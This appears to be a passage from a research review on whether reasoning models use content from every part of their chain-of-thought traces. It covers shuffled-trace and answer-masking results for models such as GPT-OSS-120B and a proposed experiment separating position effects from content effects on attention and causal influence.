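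Large reasoning models may well behave differently. Two ordinary models with 7 and 8 billion parameters copied wrong final numbers much less often, about 10% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and between 5% and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. Reasoning training may also help, since the smallest distilled R1 model copied them 71% of the time, less often than the instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size. GSM8K solutions are also short, and the model has to give a number immediately after the marker. A reasoning model generates thousands of tokens, often restates its result, and can write an explanation before it gives the final number.

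### Shuffled traces in larger models

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested much larger reasoning models on their own traces. They shuffled the lines of each trace, added the words "Thus, the answer is" and made the model complete the sentence. For programming problems, the model had to write the code immediately.

| Model | AIME 2025 | Science questions | Programming |
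|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% → 78.0% | 58.1% → 55.6% | 55.9% → 46.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% → 90.9% | 71.2% → 71.2% | 50.3% → 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% → 89.7% | 78.8% → 78.8% | 63.5% → 61.0% |

Shuffling lines hardly mattered in mathematics but lowered scores by 2.5 to 9.6 points in programming. The paper's summary reports a drop of less than half a point, which doesn't hold for programming.

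A model that only copied the last number would do badly on shuffled mathematics traces, because any line could end up last. Repetition could still explain the result, since a trace that contains its answer six times still has all six copies after shuffling. Chen, Liao and colleagues partly excluded this by masking every occurrence of the correct answer. GPT-OSS-120B then scored 73.3% with the lines in order and 71.3% with them shuffled, so it could also recover the answer from scattered intermediate results.

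They also inserted a false answer, "123", up to three times as often as the true one appeared. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy stayed at 91.3% on ordered traces but fell from 90.9% to 86.3% on shuffled ones. The false number was the same in every problem, which may have made it easy to dismiss. The test also varied only how often the number appeared, not where.

These results are good evidence that the models can use mathematical content from any part of a trace. They aren't direct evidence about attention, which the study didn't measure. The models could keep attending most to both ends of the trace and still use information from the middle, as in the letter-counting task that Xue and colleagues studied.

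In apparent contrast, Basu and Chakraborty report that OpenAI's o4-mini was very sensitive to sentence order, at 84% on GSM8K and 91% on film reviews. But when given a film review and a single step of its reasoning, o4-mini recovered its answer only 1.6% of the time, while guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%. Many of its responses probably contained no usable answer, and the same problem may have affected the shuffling test.

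### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal, not a published study. It would move the same sentence to the start, middle and end of a trace and measure attention, influence and causal importance on the same examples.

A test could use shopping problems that ask for the total cost of three separate purchases. The model works out each purchase separately, in a block that ends with a subtotal. Researchers then join the blocks in every possible order, so each subtotal appears equally often at the start, in the middle and at the end. Each subtotal appears only once, and the trace stops before the total, so the model must use all three subtotals to answer. Another sentence, which also moves between the three positions, states a plan that the question doesn't mention, such as giving the total in cents.

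Some controls would deal with the problems in the earlier experiments:

- For every sentence that the answer needs, there is a matching one that it doesn't need, with the same length and also containing a number. Comparing the two at the same place gives the effect of content, and comparing one sentence at different places gives the effect of position.
- Every trace opens and closes with the same neutral lines, so no moved sentence touches a boundary token. The padding between blocks is ordinary visible text, not whitespace or hidden tokens.
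- Irrelevant text before the question brings the prompt to 100, 1,000 or 4,000 tokens.
- The attention profile leaves out the prompt and the boundary tokens. Researchers report it with and without sinks, separately for the end-of-thinking token and each answer token.

To measure causal importance, researchers would change a subtotal from 48 to 53 and check whether the total rises by 5. In the plan, they would replace "cents" with "dollars". No other sentence in the trace depends on the altered one, so its total and direct effects are the same. They would also hide the sentence from later tokens, as Bogdan and colleagues did, to check that the answer gets the information by attending to it. They would use gradients to measure the influence of each sentence.

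The four views make different predictions:

| Condition | Masking and residual connections | Positional encoding and sinks | Training | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an unneeded sentence | Influence falls from start to end | Attention rises towards the end | Attention is higher at both ends | Attention is low everywhere |
| Moving a needed sentence | The same fall in influence | The same rise in attention | The plan gets most attention at the start, subtotals at the end | Attention is equally high everywhere |
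| Lengthening the prompt | The start loses much of its advantage | Shares within the trace don't change | Little change | Little change |
| Excluding sinks | Influence doesn't change | Any peak at the start disappears and the late one remains | Both peaks remain | Needed sentences still stand out |
| Altering a needed sentence | The answer changes most often when the sentence is at the start | It changes most often when the sentence is at the end | It changes most often when the sentence is in its usual place | It changes equally often everywhere |

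The first column concerns influence, not attention weights, and its last entry assumes that greater influence makes the model more likely to use a sentence, which no one has shown. Both views can be true. If needed sentences received more attention than others at every position, but the gap was widest at the end, then both content and recency would be affecting attention.

With 300 problems and an answer that changes 80% of the time, the difference between two positions would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a ten-point effect would be easy to detect. If a capable model used every subtotal correctly wherever it appears, researchers would need a finer measure, such as the change in the probability of the original answer.

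This design can't confirm or rule out the training view by itself, because a positional habit could come from training data that no one has examined. Doing so would still require comparing models trained on differently ordered traces. The design also uses traces that researchers assembled from separate pieces. Even if the model wrote each piece, it may process the assembled trace differently from one it wrote in one go, so researchers should first use unedited traces to check that the model shows the early-and-late pattern at all.
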